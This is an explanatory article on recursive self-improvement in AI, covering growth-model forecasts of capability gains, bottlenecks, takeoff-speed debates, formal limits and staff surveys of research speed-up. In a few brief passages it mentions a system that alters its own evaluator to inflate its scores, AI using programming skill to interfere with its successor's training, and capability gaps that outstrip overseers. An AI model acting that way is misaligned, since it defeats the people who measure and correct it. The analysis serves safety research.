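# Safety of self-improving AI when the size of each capability gain is not controlled

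## Self-improving AI and the problem of gains of unknown size

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build a better one still. This was a thought experiment for half a century. As of late 2026, the leading AI companies use their systems for a large share of the work of making the next ones, and a few start-ups work only on recursive self-improvement. One worry is that a system several generations on may no longer do what people want. Another is that a round of improvement may raise ability by an amount nobody chose or foresaw, so that the tests and safeguards people prepared don't fit the new system.

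### Good's argument and what it left open

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM, the mathematician I. J. Good (1959) expected people to use a good enough machine to design a better one, and expected an "explosion" to follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

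In his better-known version, from 1965, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote him usually omit that condition, as an article in Gizmodo noted.

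The argument gives a reason to expect improvement, but not any particular amount of it. A successor one per cent better than its designer satisfies the premises as well as one a hundred times better. Much of the later debate is about how large the improvement would be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", expected it to produce large gains. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, restated Good's point as a chain in which machines that had made themselves smarter would spot further opportunities to do so. Yudkowsky thought gradual improvement unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate; otherwise progress would level off or accelerate explosively. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), he imagined a company asking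 investors to pay for a set of tools that improve one another, and argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted Good's passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) and expressed the disagreement as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. A self-improving system adds to the effort. Determining whether the resistance grows faster requires growth models and data, not just Good's syllogism.

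### One step, taken apart

A step is one round of self-improvement, in which a changed system, the successor, replaces the current one. The capability gain is how much more the successor can do than the system it replaced.

Every step begins with a proposed change, such as a new training method, a different mix of data, or an edit to the tools the system uses. Somebody then builds the changed version, which may take minutes of editing or months of computation. A test or judge selects the better of the old and new versions. The selected version then goes into service and starts work on the next change, which makes the process recursive rather than only optimisation.

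In two small experiments, AI systems carried out some of the steps of self-improvement, but not all of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an exercise that the company repeats with each new Claude model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again. It therefore proposes, builds and selects changes, but the faster code does not become part of Claude. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an experiment closer to reproduction. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer used a single prompt to get a publicly available AI system to train a small language model from scratch, and a second prompt to have it test improvements. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that trained it, partly because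 an ordinary user gets so little computing power, so it could not have taken that system's place.

Selection needs the closest scrutiny because it determines which abilities grow. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "evaluator" for anything that turns a candidate into a quality score, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a second model acting as judge. It ranks evaluators from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and finds that the improvement researchers have demonstrated follows this ranking. But an evaluator's score covers only the abilities it tests. A laboratory that picks a change because it makes a model better at programming may also get a model that is better at breaking into computers, and the programming score will not show this.

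Chen and colleagues also sort the work by who validates a change. A person may review each change, scoring may be automatic while people audit the results and decide what goes into use, or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review. In nearly all the published work, people audit the results. The survey covers the leading laboratories only through what they publish, which is a serious limit because the most advanced loops are probably there. Another danger is that when a system can change its own evaluator, its scores can rise because the evaluation changed, so a record of steady progress is weak evidence of how capable the system has become.

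### Three processes that share a name

Researchers use "self-improvement" for at least three processes, and a gain of unknown size looks different in each.

In one form of self-improvement, an agent rewrites its own code and tools. An agent is a language model running in a loop: it reads the state of its task, acts through tools, and repeats until some condition stops it. The instructions, tool definitions, memory and program code around the model make up its harness. The agent can edit this harness, as a research system called the Darwin Gödel Machine does, without changing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A round of changes can be quick, and it produces text that a person can read. But harness changes accumulate while the system is in use. An agent that passed its safety tests in March may be noticeably different by April, with no training run in between to prompt new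 tests.

A model can also train on its own output. In STaR, a model writes out solutions to problems, a filter keeps those that reach the right answer, and training on them makes the model better at producing more. This works where a machine can check answers, as in mathematics and programming, and works less well where it cannot. With a poor filter, the model may reinforce its own errors or produce less varied output each round, so its capability can fall. The changes are in the model's weights, which nobody can read like a program, so developers depend on testing to find out how its capabilities have changed.

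In the broadest process, AI systems do a laboratory's research by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and looking for better algorithms. Systems such as AlphaEvolve have already found algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. Chen and colleagues observe that improvement in this process compounds across systems rather than within one. An idea that one model finds can go into a successor with a quite different design, along with dozens of other ideas and a larger computing budget. The resulting gain comes from all these changes together, and it is hard to predict, even for someone who has tested each change on a small model.

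People still do important parts of this research in late 2026. They choose which problems matter, judge which results to trust and notice when an approach is a dead end, according to Anthropic, and they review code that they no longer write. When the company set Claude-based agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, the agents designed every experiment, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision, and that OpenAI's automated "research intern" carried out well-defined tasks under human direction. The independent evaluator METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary of its findings, AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers and could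 not yet produce major advances on its own in the parts of training that matter most, although staff saw "signs of life".

### When a gain is uncontrolled

A capability gain is uncontrolled if nobody predicted its size, if nobody can measure it afterwards, or if nobody chose when it would happen.

Capability gains are harder to predict than a smooth trend line makes them appear. One common measure of ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. Anthropic reports about four minutes for its model of March 2024, about an hour and a half for one a year later, and twelve hours for one a year after that. The earlier trend, a doubling every seven months, implies growth by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, but the actual factors between those models were roughly 22 and 8. The three models were hand-picked, so they are weak evidence about the trend,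 but they show that the gain from one model to another can differ greatly from it.

Uncertainty about the size of gains also makes it hard to agree on precautions. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from repairing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to participants having outcomes of different sizes in mind. Some pictured today's AI made much better at hacking and proof but still confined to the digital world. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can follow, or AI that conceives of the world in ways humans cannot understand. A list of conditions that is adequate for one of these outcomes is nearly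 useless for the next.

Tests can fail to show the size of a gain when a model nears the limit of what they can measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, could work for "at least" sixteen hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. A model twice as capable might have received much the same result. Better access does not always help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain.

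Timing is the easiest of these to overlook. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic crossed the threshold without noticing, and nobody chose when that would happen. Conitzer points out more generally that there may be no sharp moment of decision unless people create one by defining a red line.

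A developer can fail to schedule a gain, to predict its size or to measure it, and these failures can occur separately. A laboratory that schedules a huge training run knows the exact date but may still misjudge how large the gain will be. An agent that edits its own tools overnight may produce a small, easily measured gain that no person scheduled. Failure of measurement is probably the worst, because a forecaster who cannot tell how large the last gain was cannot use it to correct the next forecast.

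### Speed and step size

Public discussion is mostly about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Neither figure shows how much each new system improves on the last. If the best score on an index rises twelve points in a year, the speed over that year is the same whether the gain came from twelve monthly successors, each one point better than the last, or from a single successor in December that was twelve points better.

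When AI works quickly, people can run out of time to deal with its output. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude began to produce much more code. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use by outside organisations. How fast people could patch them then limited defence, because there were too many patches to make, even though people could understand each one.

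A large step is dangerous because it can create a large capability gap, the difference in ability between a successor and its overseer. The overseer can be any combination of people, tools and trusted AI systems that checks the successor. Extra time may not close this gap. Conitzer compares the overseer to a judge who sees an opaque program label a defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to push back when a superhuman AI argues that an even more capable one is safe.

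Safety depends on how much a system has changed since someone last checked it. A compulsory waiting period between releases gives reviewers more time but does not prevent a large jump in capability from one release to the next. A cap on the size of each change prevents such jumps but lets small changes accumulate. If a system goes through thirty small changes between monthly reviews, the reviewer faces the equivalent of one large change.

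### Why engineers rely on small steps

Engineers make most complicated things safe by iterative correction, finding faults in testing or use and fixing them. AI development works this way too. Anthropic describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

Small steps make failures easier to diagnose and recover from. If version eight fails where version seven worked, the cause is probably among the few things that changed. The old tests still apply, the damage is likely to resemble damage people have dealt with before, and developers can return to version seven. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The whole process took about two hours. It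 would not have worked if repeated crashes had caused lasting harm or if the upgrade had changed too much to search through.

A large gain weakens all of this at once. The old tests may be too easy to show anything, and the successor may fail in ways its predecessor was not capable enough to attempt. Conitzer doubts that, even at the pace of the past two years, people clearly anticipated several of the new safety failures in leading models, including the details of recent hacking incidents. People found those failures as they happened and had the chance to respond. Whether people will at some point face a critical first try with no second chance is a separate dispute.

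### The quarrel over "self"

ABC News found that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any use of AI in improving a model, while others mean only a fully autonomous process. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in ABC's report that, by the looser definition, it has been happening for years, because people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. The stricter definition is also unclear. Conitzer's working group asked whether a process counts if the AI does everything except obtain hardware, or if people still approve each stage without fully understanding it.

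In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He argues that an improvement loop depends on task-specific automated stand-ins for human judgment, which someone or something must supply and revise. He compares a sealed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He cites a summer 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI models the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The models managed the engineering but did not take in feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

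That is good evidence that those models could not have run a laboratory unattended, but it is less relevant to the size of gains. A laboratory in which people choose the questions and AI does nearly everything else could still produce a successor far more capable than anyone expected, and the human involvement would not make its overseers any better prepared. For safety purposes, the broad definition is more useful, with the degree of human involvement stated separately.

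Anyone who runs or evaluates a self-improvement process must first forecast how large the next gains could be and measure whether AI is already speeding up the research. They can use those estimates to judge whether mistakes will still be correctable between steps. If that is doubtful, they need ways to limit how far one step goes and to contain a system whose abilities they do not yet know. They may be able to prove in advance that some changes are safe. For the rest, they need to test the successor before it replaces its predecessor. They also have to decide, preferably before they are under pressure to continue, what would make them stop and how they would enforce the stop.

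## Forecasting how large the next gains could be

Most forecasts of self-improvement start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, the production of new knowledge has two inputs, researchers and the existing stock of knowledge. Forecasters use it to ask what happens when the researchers are AI systems whose research makes them better.

### The growth model

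For AI, the stock of knowledge is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, a model of the same ability takes half as much computation to train. The rate at which A rises is proportional to

L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more a larger workforce gets done at one time, and it is below 1 if people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find. When β is 1, a workforce of fixed size adds the same absolute amount to A every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

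Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed substantially more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms let those chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so L grows in proportion to A. With A in place of L, the rate at which A rises becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) and therefore increases only if λ is larger than β.

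The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When r is above 1, the growing workforce more than offsets diminishing returns, and progress speeds up. When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that when r is below 1, progress gradually slows even if investment in AI-driven research continues.

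How quickly growth speeds up depends heavily on r. If β is 1, so that r equals λ, and efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, the equation implies that the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 0.9 / ((r − 1) × ln 3) years.

| r | Rise in efficiency after one year | Time until the pace is ten times faster | Total rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
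| 0.9 | 2.8 times | never | – |
| 1.0 | 3 times | never | – |
| 1.2 | 3.5 times | 4.1 years | 100,000 times |
| 1.5 | 4.9 times | 1.6 years | 100 times |
| 1.9 | 145 times | 0.9 years | 13 times |

When r is well above 1, a small error in its value greatly changes the forecast. Efficiency grows by a factor of 14 in the first year if r is 1.8, and by a factor of 145 if r is 1.9. When r is near 1, the effect of an error takes longer to appear. After one year, efficiency has grown by a factor of 2.8 if r is 0.9 and 3.5 if r is 1.2, a difference that current measurements can't reliably detect. After four years, the factors are 38 and about 38,000.

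The equation also breaks down eventually. With r at 1.9 it gives infinite efficiency after about a year, and with r at 1.2 after about four and a half years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes this would happen. They expect the model to fit only for a while. A forecaster can use it to see which way things are heading, but not to set an upper limit on a gain.

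### What the estimates of r are worth

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from the evidence then available that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automated AI research. In this debate, "intelligence explosion" usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, although some economists use the term only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

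The estimates of r that forecasters now cite most come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, they compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast the software had become more efficient. Their central values for r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

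Chan and colleagues used these figures to estimate a timeline. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They assumed that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, with each doubling taking about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If efficiency initially only triples each year, as in the example above, reaching that speed takes a little over two years with the same exponents. Whether progress ever gets that fast depends on r, while the starting pace affects how long it takes.

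The average λ of 1.40 is oddly high. Ord notes that λ in Jones's model should be no more than 1, because doubling the number of people working at once cannot normally more than double what they produce. The estimate may credit researchers with progress that came from something else, most likely computing power. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upwards. The forecast is about a fixed stock of chips, so the true value of r would be lower.

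Some errors bias the estimates in the other direction. Most estimates leave out progress after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and better tools. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in today's language models owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research would probably raise r, because universities have added people and computers more slowly than companies.

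They also used a method that does not rely on papers. From OpenAI's spending and staff numbers for 2022 to 2025, they estimated yearly growth of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, both as continuous rates, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight. Efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing output growth by the weighted growth of inputs gives an r of about 0.96, very close to the threshold of 1. Both methods are reasonable, but their central estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

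It is also unclear what A should measure. Running models more efficiently increases the number of AI researchers, while training them more efficiently makes the researchers better. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, but converting better researchers into an equivalent number of ordinary ones is guesswork. Even an enormous number of copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would contribute very little to research, and many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

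More data would help, but only up to a point. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns that are weak at one level of capability can become strong at another. He still counts a measured return above 1 as evidence for an explosion. However, behaviour near that threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences, and measures of AI capability are rough.

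### Nine per cent against fifteen

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a slight increase in one model's capability raises the capability of the next, a question closer to what a laboratory can observe. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

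Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and trace the effects of a one-point gain. A model that scores a point higher raises research effort by some percentage, which raises algorithmic efficiency by an amount that depends on r. Higher efficiency then makes the next model more capable. The historical relation between compute and index scores implies a gain of about 6.5 points for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of efficiency. If the extra point produces more than one further point, the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. With that value, each point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

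Nobody has properly measured how much each additional point of model capability speeds up engineers, so the estimate here is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

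This is fair evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself over that period. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of the company's own staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Even if engineers did work four times faster, research would speed up by less than that, because it also needs computing power for experiments.

But the average may hide a recent rise in returns. If the first eight points had brought engineers nothing and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect returns to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

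The threshold also depends on r. At Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, 1.9, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, so the observed 9% would be enough. It would fall about as far if efficiency were growing tenfold a year, as one newer estimate suggests, and research inputs were growing no faster than before. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs have grown much faster than the calculation assumes, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore not a dependable safety margin, although the comparison does show which numbers a laboratory should track.

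People's forecasts vary about as much as those from models. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and practised forecasters gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a simple model by Thomas Kwa, summarised in METR's *Notes*, AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

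### What could slow the loop

The full-automation version of the model includes only labour and ideas. Real research also needs experiments, data and time, and AI may be unable to do some of the work.

Of the factors that could slow AI progress, computing power for experiments has the most evidence, but that evidence conflicts. Economists ask whether labour can substitute for compute. If it can, a huge AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully. If the two are strong complements, extra researchers would mostly sit idle waiting for compute. A common formula measures substitutability with a parameter ρ (rho), which is negative for complements. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that at ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times.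 This cap is as sensitive to ρ as the growth model is to r. If both inputs have equal weight, the cap is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 times at −0.2, 4 times at −0.5, and about 1,000 times at −0.1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic model, the two are substitutes, and software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. The second model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, and in it labour and compute are complements. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether that assumption is made.

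Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, although researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do it. Greater efficiency does not settle the matter, because experiments then need less compute but the frontier they need to imitate becomes more advanced. Ho and Whitfill calculate that even if labour can partly replace compute, r falls to a third of its estimated value when compute accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research. This would lower r from 1.2 to 0.4, or from 1.9 to about 0.6, which is enough to stop an explosion in either case. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much they invent.

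Training compute can also limit the gains from new algorithms, because some of them help much only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a big advantage at high compute but a modest one at low compute. If most discoveries are like this, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would accumulate ideas that it could not fully use.

Data limits progress more in some fields than in others. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can avoid this problem by generating attempts and learning from the ones that pass a check. This partly works in AI research too, because an agent can run a change and see whether training gets faster. Biology depends much more on slow, noisy feedback from the physical world. Some researchers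 think that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is better data. If so, part of the historical gain came from improvements such as filtering web text, which may not be repeatable.

The time each round of self-improvement takes may be the most reliable limit on the speed of growth, although it has had little study. Leading training runs can last three months or more. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however much each round adds. He thinks generation times will reach a minimum, because rewriting an agent's tools takes seconds but affects only a small part of what makes a system good at research, while pretraining takes months and a new chip-making process takes decades. Progress would then speed up as machines replaced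 people, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and flatten as it approached some ceiling.

Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by shortening training. It is unknown how much of the delay either method could remove.

AI also does some tasks badly. GPT-6, for instance, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, which would produce growth spurts. If training requires two processes and AI can improve only one, the total computing power needed falls toward the amount the other process uses, and progress stalls. Some components are also close to their limits. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, it can improve by at most a factor of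 two.

A spurt of this kind can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration temporarily, and it can be confined to narrow abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term AI is more likely to advance quickly in programming, mathematics and other work that machines can check, while the rest of the economy lags. Such a narrow gain could still be dangerous, because programming ability would help an AI system interfere with its successor's training.

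Besides these technical limits, politics and money also affect how large the next gains could be. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Revenue from better AI has the opposite effect because it pays for more chips and data, although those take longer to arrive than a software update.

### Why one step may exceed the trend

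The growth models describe smooth curves, but a person responsible for a self-improvement process has to deal with individual successors, and a successor can be far above the curve in several ways.

Removing a bottleneck can speed up progress sharply. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it becomes faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Even if AI does its share instantly, the time people take to do the rest limits the speed-up. Raising AI's share from 90% to 99% therefore raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times.

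The limit rises slowly at first and then very quickly. At 26%, about the share that Claude already leads at Anthropic, the limit is 1.35 times if AI gives no help with the rest. Going from 50% to 60% raises it from 2 to 2.5 times, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100 times. A successor that is only slightly better on average, but can do the last few tasks that needed people, could therefore change the pace of research more than all its predecessors combined.

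Two things weaken this effect. AI still takes time to do its share of the work, so at 20 times human speed, raising that share from 90% to 99% increases the overall speed-up from about 7 times to about 17. Laboratories can also reorganise research to rely less on whatever remains slow. But applying the law requires knowing which tasks remain, and a hard task that nobody has listed keeps the speed-up low until it suddenly stops being a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will be difficult to automate. They cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite such tasks.

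A company's existing computing power is another source of large gains. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a job lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would provide 20 million researcher-days of work per day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If a successor model reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as current models, the effective workforce could therefore grow a thousandfold without new chips, as soon as the company decides to move compute from other uses. Research would speed up by much less than a thousand times, because the limits on experiments would still apply.

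A new method can also release gains that have built up over time. In one simple model from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms improve capability only up to the level that training compute can exploit. If a laboratory's algorithms are well ahead of that level, a training run with five times the compute gives 25 times the result, instead of the five times given by the usual formula. A forecast extrapolated from earlier runs would therefore be too low by a factor of five. A system working on narrow benchmarks might also discover a much more general method, such as a way for models to learn efficiently while in use, and narrow progress could quickly become broad.

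The least obvious cause of large steps is fast research combined with slow training runs. If a laboratory replaces its model every three months while efficiency triples each year, each replacement is about 1.3 times as efficient as the last. If research then runs ten times as fast but replacements still take three months, each one includes 30 months of progress at the old pace and is nearly 16 times as efficient as the last. Under the relation that Cunningham and colleagues use, each step grows from about 2 points on the index to about 18, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Replacing models less often can therefore make each step larger, so a forecast has to include the expected time between successors.

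### The dispute over sudden jumps

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, have long disagreed about whether capability itself will jump. Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that because many people are trying to build useful AI, somebody will have a slightly worse system that already has large effects before anyone has one that transforms research. The world would see those effects coming. His test is that global output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

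Yudkowsky expects the important abilities to arrive more abruptly. He sees human intelligence as a break with the past that did not need recursive self-improvement, since evolution was working on brains in the same way as before. He also points to Go, where programs went from far below professional level to far above every human player in about two years, mainly because their designers improved and simplified the architecture.

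Christiano argues that Go programs improved suddenly because Go was not a competitive industry. Few people were investing heavily in it, so big improvements were left for the first well-funded team. Where many companies compete, they find such improvements early and in small pieces. Yudkowsky replies that companies may be competing to improve a shallow kind of intelligence that sells well at every stage, while a deeper kind brings in little money until it works. Nobody would have invested in the deeper kind, so a jump like the one in Go could happen even in a competitive market.

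Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether partial versions of a dangerous ability are worth paying for. Christiano seems to have the stronger case on AI research ability, because partial automation is obviously valuable, the leading companies are all pursuing it, and it has arrived in stages. His argument is weaker for abilities that nobody is selling. It also concerns changes visible to the world as a whole, but companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so much of the change could happen out of public view.

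Even if Christiano is right that progress will be continuous, individual steps may be large. In the example of the three-month training run, ideas accumulate smoothly, but the overseer still has to deal with a successor 18 points ahead. Continuous progress gives useful warning that large steps are coming, but the steps will be small only if somebody shortens the interval between successors or limits what goes into each one.

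### Formal limits on self-improvement

Several mathematical results appear to promise a ceiling. If they did, forecasting would be much easier.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a system that proposes changes to its own program and a gate that decides whether to apply each one. In general, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every change that improves the system and reject all others. Randomised gates with limited error do no better. This follows from a form of self-reference like the one that makes it impossible to decide in general whether a program will ever stop.

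This result limits how well changes can be judged, but it does not bound how good the accepted changes can be. A gate that wrongly rejects most improvements may still accept an enormous one. The paper also shows that the impossibility disappears if each test has a fixed budget and the proposals come from a known, finite list, as in any real laboratory. However, the budgeted score can then keep rising over repeated updates while true performance falls.

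*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two older theorems. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program improves it. By a result related to Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so it cannot fully certify a successor that reasons in the same way. According to the paper, these obstacles constrain recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". Developers can make do with changes that are probably good, as they do now.

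Other results address how far improvement can go, but they rest on assumptions that the leading laboratories do not satisfy. Chen and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Hector Zenil that a model training on its own output cannot improve without limit unless it gets a continuing supply of outside information or can construct symbolic models. Laboratories continually supply outside information through proof checkers, program tests and real experiments. Tom Schaul argues in a more optimistic position paper that even a closed system could master any ability if it had informative feedback that matched the goal, broad enough experience and enough capacity. The two arguments are compatible, and both make improvement depend on the quality of the feedback.

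Another theorem in the survey is that a system that revises itself a finite number of times remains in the same class of computation. Such revision therefore cannot produce a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer could solve. But the same class includes both a slow program and one that does the same work a million times faster, and presumably both a weak research assistant and a system that outperforms every human scientist.

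Jafari and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) is more useful for forecasting because it models capability as depending on resources (compute, data, energy and capital) and the policies that govern them. It derives conditions under which physical and informational limits prevent capability from becoming infinite in finite time. Someone who knows how fast a laboratory can obtain power and chips could check those conditions. Even if they hold, finite gains could still be very large.

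AI capability must have a ceiling, and r must eventually fall below 1 as systems approach it. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and training data that lacks information about parts of the world. He thinks progress could stall well below the limits of intelligence. No one has shown how far current systems are from any of these ceilings. Gains could also be dangerous even if they were far from infinite. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

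## Measuring whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A forecast of the next capability gain depends on how much research speeds up when models improve. A reported speed-up may mean that people finish a task sooner with AI, that the whole research staff gets more done, or that the company's models improve faster. These figures can differ greatly. A tenfold speed-up on coding tasks raises a researcher's total output by much less than tenfold, because coding is only part of the job. It speeds up model progress even less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

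### Staff surveys

In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average answer had reached about twelve times by October. That figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

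Speed can also increase more than the value of the work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as letting its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passed, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article calls this very unlikely.

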